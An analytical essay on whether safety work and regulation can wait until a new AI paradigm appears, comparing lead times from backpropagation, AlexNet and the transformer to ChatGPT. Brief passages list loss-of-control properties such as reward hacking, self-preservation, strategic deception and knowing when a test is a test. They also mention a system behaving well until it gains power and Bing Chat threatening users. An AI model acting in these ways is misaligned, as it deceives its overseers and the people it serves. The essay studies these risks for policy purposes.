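# Is there enough warning between a new AI paradigm appearing and it becoming dangerous?

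## What the question asks and how warning time is measured

Most leading AI systems today share a design called the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it in June 2017 as a better way to translate English into German and French. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the design to the general public, came out on 30 November 2022, almost five and a half years later. Suppose the transformer had turned out to lead to a catastrophe, and nobody had begun work on safeguards or laws until that paper appeared. Would that have been enough time, and will the next method of comparable importance allow as much?

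Some people hold that the most dangerous AI will need a method that nobody has invented yet, and that safety work and regulation can wait until that AI exists and people can observe its risks. This wait-and-see strategy has a respectable motive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that do nothing or do harm, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Whether waiting is sound depends on how long a new method takes to become dangerous and how long researchers and lawmakers need to respond.

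### How large a change makes a new paradigm

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it broadly for everything that a scientific community shares, from theories and instruments to values, and narrowly for a single exemplary piece of work that others take as their model, such as Newton's *Principia*. In AI, a paradigm is a general way of building systems that many later systems rely on. This definition doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as a new paradigm, and people who argue about "new paradigms" often have different sizes in mind.

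Deep learning is a large paradigm. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. To train the network, programmers run examples through it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so programmers don't have to write down how the network should do its task. Deep learning uses networks with many layers and trains them on a lot of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model.

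The transformer is a smaller change within deep learning, a particular way of arranging a neural network. Most earlier translation networks processed a sentence one position at a time, which made it hard to split the work among many chips. The transformer instead uses "attention", a mechanism that weighs how relevant each word is to every other, and can process all the positions at once during training. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. It beat the best earlier English–German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Processing all the positions at once also made the design easy to enlarge. According to Bengio and colleagues, training a leading model now takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and weeks or months.

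The systems that developers enlarged were mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then goes through further training to make it useful. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard and penalises those that don't. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people rank alternative answers and used the rankings to set the rewards.

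Reasoning training is a smaller change still. Starting in 2024, developers applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so that a language model would work through a problem at length before answering. The resulting reasoning models still use the transformer and are still trained on text, and they differ mainly in a later stage of training. Many other improvements are so small that nobody would call them paradigms. Together with the larger changes, they make up algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute.

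In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander draws this history as a family tree and asks where the branch leading to human-level AI will split off. On his reading, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the branch may lie within deep learning but outside LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines the current paradigm much more broadly, by three ideas: scaling up compute and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. Under that definition, a replacement for the transformer could easily still belong to the current paradigm.

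So "AI needs a new paradigm" can predict a modest change or a drastic one, and the size of the change affects how much time there is to prepare. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, but they concede that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if developers abandoned it. A smaller change would probably leave more of the existing safety work usable. It would also be quicker for a laboratory to adopt and easier for outsiders to miss.

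### Four dates and one test

Warning time starts at the first demonstration, which is the first public result showing that a new method can do something earlier methods could not. For the transformer, that was the translation result of June 2017, which did not look like a warning.

Recognition is the date on which those who must act accept that the method matters. This date is imprecise because researchers, company managers and legislators reach it at different times. Even the developers can be late. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch of ChatGPT was so low-key that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Staff who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached 1 million in five days. These bets were about popularity, so they don't prove that anyone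 misjudged what the model could do, but public attention often prompts governments to act.

Kuhn's work offers a reason to expect such delays. Scientists' training commits them to the paradigm they work in, and they ignore conflicting results or explain them away for as long as they can. The delays may be shorter in AI than in the natural sciences Kuhn studied, because researchers can show within weeks that a new method works on a shared test, though this helps specialists more than it helps a parliament.

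Wide deployment is the use of a method's products by many people or firms, as distinct from laboratory results. The danger date is the date from which systems built by the method could cause severe harm, through misuse or their own unintended behaviour. Danger may not always follow wide deployment, though with the transformer it arguably did. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimate in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

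*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when, later, it measurably changes society. Safety policy cannot wait for the third moment, as labour policy can, because a dangerous capability may matter before many people have it. One criminal group with a stolen copy or one system misbehaving inside a laboratory might be enough to cause harm. Companies also normally have new capabilities before the public does. OpenAI says the model underneath ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, many months before the public saw the product. If a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot recall the model later.

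Three intervals follow from these dates. Lead time runs from first demonstration to the danger date. Recognition delay runs from first demonstration to recognition, and response time from recognition until working safeguards or enforceable rules are in place. Waiting is enough only if

recognition delay + response time ≤ lead time.

Wide deployment affects the formula only indirectly, because it often prompts recognition, and it can come too late. For illustration, if the transformer's five and a half years were a lead time, a government that took notice after one year would have had about four and a half years to act, while one that took notice when ChatGPT became famous would have had no time left.

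The condition has to hold separately for technical safeguards and for law, since neither can fully replace the other. It also has to hold with a margin, because all three intervals are uncertain. If the best guesses for the two sides are equal, waiting fails roughly half the time. Work done in advance helps by shortening the response. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly at any point.

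There is no reason to assume that the next paradigm would also take the five and a half years that passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that most of that time was spent scaling up, and that this work is now done, so a laboratory that believed in a new method could give it enormous computing power almost at once. The argument is good if the new method works well with the chips and data that companies already own. A method that needed different hardware would benefit much less from the earlier scaling.

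Lead time would also shrink if progress came in a discontinuity, a jump in some measure of progress far above its past trend. Researchers express the size of a jump as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. But they put no limit on the speed of progress in calendar time, since AI could accelerate the research itself. Even smooth progress could therefore leave parliaments and research groups, which work in calendar time, too little time to respond.

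### What counts as dangerous

Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" for incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and leave the exact threshold to society. A fatal self-driving car crash does not qualify, because ordinary cars crash every day. For such lesser harms, they recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. The first severe harm anyone observes may already be a disaster, so the danger date marks when such harm becomes possible, not when it happens.

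Serious misuse and loss of control both matter for the danger date. In serious misuse, a person uses an AI system for something like attacking critical infrastructure or making a biological weapon, whereas in loss of control the adversary is the system itself. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define it more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The stricter definition is the better guide to the danger date, because plenty of harmless software would sometimes meet the broader one.

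Either danger could arise before superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems short of human-level generality might already pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It matters mostly for loss of control, and it can fail in undramatic ways. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An aligned system stays controllable, but Uuk and colleagues note that a controllable system need not be aligned, because monitoring and restrictions might contain one with the wrong goals. Safeguards can therefore work by improving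 either training or containment.

Researchers cannot directly measure when a new AI paradigm becomes dangerous, so they use proxies. For misuse, these are tests of specific abilities and records of what attackers do. Testers check, for example, whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, or how many flaws it finds in real software. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the flaws. A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a test that shows one, but it may be the earliest signal available.

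For loss of control, Uuk and colleagues list eight properties to look for: agency, autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new machines), pursuit of a wrongly learned goal as in the coin experiment, persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes), self-preservation, situational awareness (including knowing that a test is a test) and strategic deception. They graded 19 studies on how well each measured what it set out to measure. They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible", autonomous replication "speculative" and situational awareness "weakly implausible". These ratings grade the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities.

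The last of those ratings shows how proxies can be wrong. The study appeared in October 2026 but covers systems available up to mid-2025, and the tests of self-knowledge it reviewed could not distinguish awareness from memorised text. Eight months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models regularly identify test prompts as tests. A lag of more than a year is serious if the lead time is only a year or two. Proxies can also overstate the danger, since many of the alarming results come from artificial set-ups and may not carry over to ordinary use. For the most dangerous abilities, a realistic test may never be possible, because no responsible laboratory would let a system actually escape.

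Several kinds of evidence bear on the intervals, and each has a weakness. Theoretical arguments can show that a short lead time is possible but rarely estimate its length. The history of AI methods provides real dates for only a handful of cases. Other technologies add more cases, but software spreads in ways that a reactor or a vaccine cannot. Measurements of current systems cover only methods that already exist. Forecasters address the future directly, but Sarma and colleagues stress that forecasts of human-level AI have almost no track record. The pace of past safety research and lawmaking is well documented but may be a poor guide to what people would do under time pressure.

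## Arguments for waiting and for preparing early

People who argue for waiting mostly accept that advanced AI will eventually need safety work, but they doubt that the work is productive yet. Engineers make a machine safe by studying how it works and how it fails, so work that starts before the machine exists may be wasted, and early rules may forbid the wrong things.

### The case for waiting

In a passage copied into the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects AI to become safe through repeated refinement, as cars and aeroplanes did. He thinks small errors along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity, and he considers the discussion idle until someone has a "semi credible design". TechSpot reports that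 he made a similar comparison to the BBC, using 1930 as the date. According to Gizmodo, he also told the Financial Times that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

LeCun is right that safety engineers learn from machines that already exist. Nobody in 1920 could have found the metal fatigue that broke up two Comet airliners in 1954. But his comparison with jet engines also assumes that AI will develop on a similar timetable. Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and the Comet began carrying passengers in 1952. Engineers had 22 years between a design on paper and the first paying passengers, and a crash killed at most a planeload of people. LeCun told TIME that airliners needed decades of fine tuning to become very safe, and the magazine's editors added a note about the harm done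 during that trial and error. If an AI method had a lead time of two years, or if its first serious accident could spread beyond one machine, the history of jets would be a poor guide to it.

Another difficulty is that LeCun already has a design. He wants to replace language models, which he considers uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat, with systems that plan towards explicit objectives. These would use a "joint embedding predictive architecture", a network that learns to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable detail. He says this approach will make AI safe and steerable. If the design is definite enough to support that claim, other people can already start checking it.

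The economist Robin Hanson makes a fuller argument, because he considers the drawbacks of starting early. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he writes that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they did concrete tasks. He adds that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will buy much more analysis later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He says most problems resemble car crashes, which are small and frequent and leave actual wreckage that people can learn from. Nuclear engineers do analyse accidents that never happen, but they start from a particular plant and ask what follows if a particular pipe bursts.

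Hanson would keep between ten and a hundred people thinking about what might go wrong with AI, and would perhaps set up a tracking system to show when everyone else should start. He worries that loud early warnings will use up public trust, as enthusiasts for space colonies have done by announcing for fifty years that the time is now. He acknowledges that his argument would fail if powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump at an unpredictable moment, because only work done beforehand would help. He considers this unlikely, because progress in most fields comes from many small advances, and even a big idea needs many small ones to make it work.

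Much of this depended on Hanson's belief in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The argument about money is very sensitive to that belief. At a real return of 5% a year, savings grow about 130-fold in a century but only 16% in three years, which is too little to make up for three years of lost research. Hanson also said he would trust the judgment of researchers with long and broad experience of AI, who agreed at the time that human-level AI was not close. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind surely have that experience, and they now find powerful AI by 2030 plausible. Hanson's own rule is that people should build up a field shortly before they need it, which means building it now if 2030 is plausible.

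Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, object mainly to early restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is really zero and that further research could settle the matter. Waiting therefore gives researchers time to learn more about it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then resolved the question. The chance of a nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement will resolve it in the same way.

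Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to filter out bad systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This filter would catch a system that fails openly, but not one that behaves well until it has power. They treat that possibility as an engineering problem to be handled with better detection. That may be right, but someone would have to develop the detection before such a system gained power.

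They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, rather than wait and see. They would start with "no regret" measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, including research on risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that slow adoption offers no protection from attackers, who can use a new capability without reorganising a company first. They also concede that the US federal government has done little to build resilience, even where both camps agree on the measures.

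Shah and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that premature rules can backfire, and mention that airline deregulation in the United States brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For severe harms, however, they want the kind of precaution that Manhattan Project physicists took when they calculated whether a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Even so, they would put off work on severe risks that would need capabilities nobody can yet foresee. Researchers can design safeguards far more easily once they know how a capability will arise, and by then the evidence may show that the worry was unfounded.

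This is the most careful argument for waiting, and its conditions are explicit. Capabilities must grow without large jumps, which Shah and colleagues support with evidence from past AI progress, and safety research must accelerate too. Someone also has to keep watching for the deferred risks. One risk they deferred in 2025 was goal drift, in which a system learns so much in use that its goals change after training. They deferred it partly because they judged that models were still too poor at learning new things in use, and they pointed to the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of that skill. In May 2025 François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 3% on a harder version of the test. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to figures from the test's organiser that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets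 Dumb*. Puzzle scores don't show that any model's goals have drifted, but part of the reason for deferring this risk held for only about eighteen months, so a decision to wait needs a review date.

### What theories of timing recommend

The economic theory of when to wait can support either waiting or preparing early, depending on which step can't be undone. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, after learning more about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk should treat losing the chance to use that later information as a reason not to develop now. Economists call the value of this chance the quasi-option value.

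A simplified version with two periods shows how it works. Suppose that releasing a technology now earns *b* in the first period. In the second period everyone learns whether it is harmless, with probability *p* and a gain of *G*, or harmful, with a loss of *L*. Then

value of releasing now = *b* + *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

value of waiting, then releasing only if harmless = *pG*

Releasing now is better than waiting only if *b* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If *b* = 3, *p* = 0.9, *G* = 10 and *L* = 50, an immediate release is worth 7, but waiting is worth 9.

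Here releasing the technology is the permanent step, so the theory recommends holding AI back. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies the same reasoning to legislation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A government that has not yet regulated holds what finance calls a real option, the right but not the obligation to act later, and legislating before it knows where the problems are gives up some of that flexibility. He argues that existing law already covers a good deal in the meantime, and cites more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

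Rinehart's argument is sound for harms that people can repair. It is weaker for severe harm, because a parliament can amend a bad law, however slowly, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Waiting can also remove the option of having a law in force in time. If a law takes three years to pass and enforce, work on it has to start at least three years before the danger arrives, when the danger may still look hypothetical.

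Both versions assume that information arrives while people wait. But people learn a lot about AI by using it, so holding a system back also delays some of that learning, which favours limited release over none. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to allow disastrous misuse. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, and a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to go back. Society should therefore adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as a period without disaster makes the danger look less likely. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Competing firms in the model adopt too fast because other people bear part of the damage.

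So the model supports early restraint, provided that the danger comes through adoption. It applies much less to a system that could cause severe harm from inside the laboratory that built it, or to someone who steals a copy, because delaying the system's use in hospitals and banks would not help in either case.

David Collingridge described the same tension without a formal model in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge's dilemma is that society can easily change a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma assumes that a technology becomes harder to change as it spreads, which is certainly true of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge recommended making decisions that remain easy to correct rather than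 regulating everything early. His argument therefore favours early work that keeps later choices open over early rules that try to get the details right.

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, does the most good. He argued that specific research suffers from "nearsightedness": the further away a threat is, the more likely a researcher is to work on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. Other work is better done early because its benefits accumulate, such as correcting the general direction, acquiring skills, and raising money or recruiting people. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end does not speed it up much, though Ord was less certain of this than of his other points.

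Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead, so he thought that specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The case for doing specific research now is stronger if the danger may be five years away. Researchers can see the problem more clearly, recruitment has little time to produce results, and research that must happen in sequence could become the bottleneck. Ord has not adopted the short estimate himself. He said in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date and that people should plan for the whole range. A sensible plan probably includes some specific research in case the date is early and some recruitment in case it is late.

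Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock reach a similar conclusion about governments in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to avoid over-regulation for now but to hire expert staff, open secure channels for information from AI companies and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Such capacity takes years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable may not finish in time. Rinehart's option is useful only to a government that can exercise it, and Winter and Bullock are in effect describing the capacity a government would need to do so.

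### Whether evidence will come in time

These theories assume that waiting produces evidence and that people then act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late, which is hard mainly because either assumption could be wrong. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. This was a fair description of the evidence, but the first such evidence of a harm that large might be the disaster itself.

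In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that the available evidence is also biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure, and companies that regulation would affect pay for much of the research. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests delayed regulation by demanding more proof. That history is a reason to ask who is demanding more proof about AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

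Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each.

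Critics fear that reporting requirements will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this will happen only if the reported information persuades people that heavier rules are necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A bigger problem for a new paradigm is that many reporting requirements cover only models above some threshold of cost or training compute. Casper and colleagues defend these thresholds as the best proxy available for now, but a new method that needed much less compute could become dangerous below the threshold, where its developers would not have to report it.

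Even excellent evidence may not persuade people in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on alignment, argued that no event before the arrival of human-level AI would create general agreement that it was near. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful less because it proves there is a fire than because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

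He saw no equivalent for AI. Researchers judge how far away an achievement is by how hard it would be with their current tools, and those tools will still feel clumsy shortly before better ones make the achievement easy. If he is right, expert opinion should lag most when a new paradigm appears, because the experts' experience comes from the old one.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim rules out any warning that everybody accepts, and nobody can test that until it is too late. A milder version is easier to believe. ChatGPT alarmed many people and got governments' attention, but it produced no consensus about how near or how serious the danger was. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else, also think experts are unlikely to agree about AI risk, because the two camps interpret the same evidence differently. If so, waiting for consensus puts no upper limit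 on a government's recognition delay. A government could instead decide in advance which test results or incidents would trigger action. The trigger does not have to be actual harm, since scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that the next paradigm has a 25% chance of a 1-year lead time, a 50% chance of 3 years, and a 25% chance of 8 years. Recognizing it takes 1 year, and a response that starts from nothing takes another 3. Waiting therefore requires 4 years and succeeds only if the lead time is 8, so it has a 75% chance of failing. The average lead time is 3.75 years, so a planner who looked only at the average would think that 4 years was almost fast enough.

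Now suppose earlier preparation cuts the response time to 1 year, because trained people, working tests and draft laws already exist. The total time falls to 2 years, and the chance of failure falls to 25%.

That result assumes that the preparation fits the new method. If it fits with probability *q* and is otherwise useless, the chance of failure is

25% × *q* + 75% × (1 − *q*) = 75% − 50% × *q*.

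| Strategy | Years needed | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 + 3 = 4 | 75% |
| Prepare, certain to fit | 1 + 1 = 2 | 25% |
| Prepare, 80% chance of fitting | 2 or 4 | 35% |
| Prepare, 40% chance of fitting | 2 or 4 | 55% |
| Prepare, 10% chance of fitting | 2 or 4 | 70% |
| No preparation, but immediate recognition | 0 + 3 = 3 | 25% |

Whether a small improvement justifies preparing early depends on how much harm failure would do. If that harm is *D* and the chance that the preparation fits is *q*, the preparation is worth up to 50% × *q* × *D*. At a 10% chance, that is 5% of *D*, which justifies a lot of preparation if *D* is a catastrophe but little if *D* is a run of minor accidents that engineers could fix afterwards. The formula may overstate the value of preparation because it ignores the harm that preparation might do if it doesn't fit, such as locking in bad rules or making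 people feel safer than they are.

In the last row of the table, immediate recognition does as much good as cutting two years from the response, and it doesn't require anyone to guess how the new method will work. But it leaves less slack, because with a lead time of 3 years the safeguards would be ready just as the danger began. Hanson's tracking system and the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues propose would both help shorten the recognition delay.

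The chance that preparation fits the new paradigm also depends on what people prepare. A technique that monitors a model's written reasoning is useless for a system that doesn't reason in writing, whereas experienced testers, secure data centres and a duty to report incidents would suit almost any kind of AI. Such general preparation might save less time. Suppose it cut the response time only from three years to two but had a 90% chance of fitting. The chance of failure would be 30%, compared with 55% for specialised work that saved two years but had a 40% chance of fitting. In the three-year case, however, the general preparation would again finish only just in time.

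## From first demonstration to wide use: deep learning, transformers and chatbots

The histories of deep learning and the transformer provide real lead times to replace invented ones, at least up to wide deployment. People still disagree about when, or whether, either paradigm became dangerous, but the dates of the papers and products are much clearer.

### Seven dates

Deep learning still depends on backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights by working backwards from the output layer to the input. Researchers had found versions of it before, but it became famous through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in *Nature* in October 1986.

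The method's great public success came 26 years later, in a yearly competition where programs sorted photographs from ImageNet, a huge labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a network now called AlexNet. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The network had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

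By May 2013, Google was using a similar network in a mass product that let people search their own photos for things like flowers or jet skis without labelling the photos first. According to *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), the company took the research from an academic laboratory to launch in a little over six months.

Vaswani and colleagues submitted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017. In October 2018 Google researchers presented BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words and then set records on many language tests. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a far larger transformer that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples of it, followed on 28 May 2020, and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The intervals between these dates, in years, are:

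| From ↓ to → | AlexNet | Photo search | Transformer | BERT | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (Oct 1986) | 26.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 36.1 |
| AlexNet (Sept 2012) | | 0.6 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Photo search (May 2013) | | | 4.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Transformer (June 2017) | | | | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| BERT (Oct 2018) | | | | | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | | | | | | 2.5 |

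The end points are as debatable as the starting points. Banks were using a small neural network to read cheques in the 1990s. Google began putting transformers into its translation service in 2018 and used BERT, a transformer, in its search engine from October 2019, so very many people were relying on transformers three years before ChatGPT, mostly without knowing it. The transformer therefore reached wide deployment in less than two and a half years, and the familiar figure of five and a half years is how long it took to become famous.

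### Counting from 1986 or from 2012

Deep learning reached Google's photo search more than 26 years after backpropagation was described in 1986, but less than eight months after AlexNet in 2012. Either could count as the first demonstration. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation could create useful new features and that this distinguished it from earlier, simpler methods. AlexNet recognised ordinary photographs far better than any program before it.

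Hansen Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum, explains in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025) that the long delay occurred because neural networks could not consistently beat rival methods until large amounts of training data and cheap computing power arrived from outside AI. The web made the data available, and Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford had organised it into ImageNet by 2009. Graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, provided the computing power, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that made them much easier to use for purposes other than graphics. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two Nvidia cards in a bedroom at his parents' house.

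Rosenberg gives much the same explanation from Google's side. The company was using a type of network that LeCun had developed in the 1990s, but training it with better techniques. Ten years earlier, running a network that complex on even one image would have been a huge task, but by 2013 Google could run it on billions.

So the count from 1986 mostly measures how long the world took to produce the missing chips and data. It is a reasonable guide to a future method that needs something nobody has yet, such as a new kind of chip. The count from 2012 is a better guide to a method that works with what laboratories already own. The next paradigm's equivalent of 1986 may already have happened, in a paper that few people cite, leaving only its equivalent of 2012 to come.

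The starting point could also be dated to 2011, when a group in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests with DanNet, a network of the same general type as AlexNet that also ran on GPUs. Hsu writes that these results came from smaller collections of pictures and did not change the field's direction. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence in October 2012, veteran vision researchers were still unconvinced, though LeCun, who attended, called it a turning point. The share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks went from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

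Google's engineers built similar models, found that they had twice the average precision of the other approaches they had tried, and bought the rights to the technology. Google had a product to improve, and it recognised the method's value sooner than many academics whose field the method was about to take over. If that is typical, a government that relies on the consensus of established experts will usually learn that a new method matters after companies have started building with it.

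The choice of starting date matters less than it seems for judging whether waiting would have worked in a past case. An earlier date lengthens the lead time and the recognition delay by the same amount, so the time left to respond, which runs from recognition to danger, stays the same. Someone who first took deep learning seriously in 2012 could not have used the 26 years after 1986 to prepare. But the starting date matters a great deal for predicting the next lead time from earlier ones.

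### Promising methods that did not take over

These chronologies also suffer from hindsight. A chronology can start with the transformer paper in June 2017 because we now know that the paper mattered. People at the time had to pick it out from many other promising papers, including one on capsule networks at the same conference.

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton presented capsule networks in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs a single number, while a capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that a particular object or part of an object is in the picture, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and angle. Each capsule sends most of its output to the higher-level capsule that best agrees with it. In theory, this would let the network assemble objects from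 their parts, such as a face from eyes and a mouth, and recognise them from angles that were not in its training data.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted both papers, wrote that the idea "could really take off". Another thought the results were "not very strong" because the tests hardly went beyond handwritten digits. Reviews of the transformer paper by Vaswani and colleagues were also mixed, though warmer. One reviewer called it "already the talk of the community" and expected it to affect language processing almost at once. The other two reviews were briefer or asked for clearer definitions, and none of the three mentioned a use outside language.

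Outside the conference, capsules may well have had better publicity than the transformer. Hinton had been right about neural networks when most researchers had given up on them. The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) reports that he told the New York Times "History is going to repeat itself", then added "I think". Ontario's science minister quoted the newspaper's article while praising Hinton's work. In November 2017, *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017), a post on The Morning Paper, a blog that explains computer science papers, listed three recent pieces of AI research that had caused big excitement. The list included capsules but not the transformer, which was then five months old.

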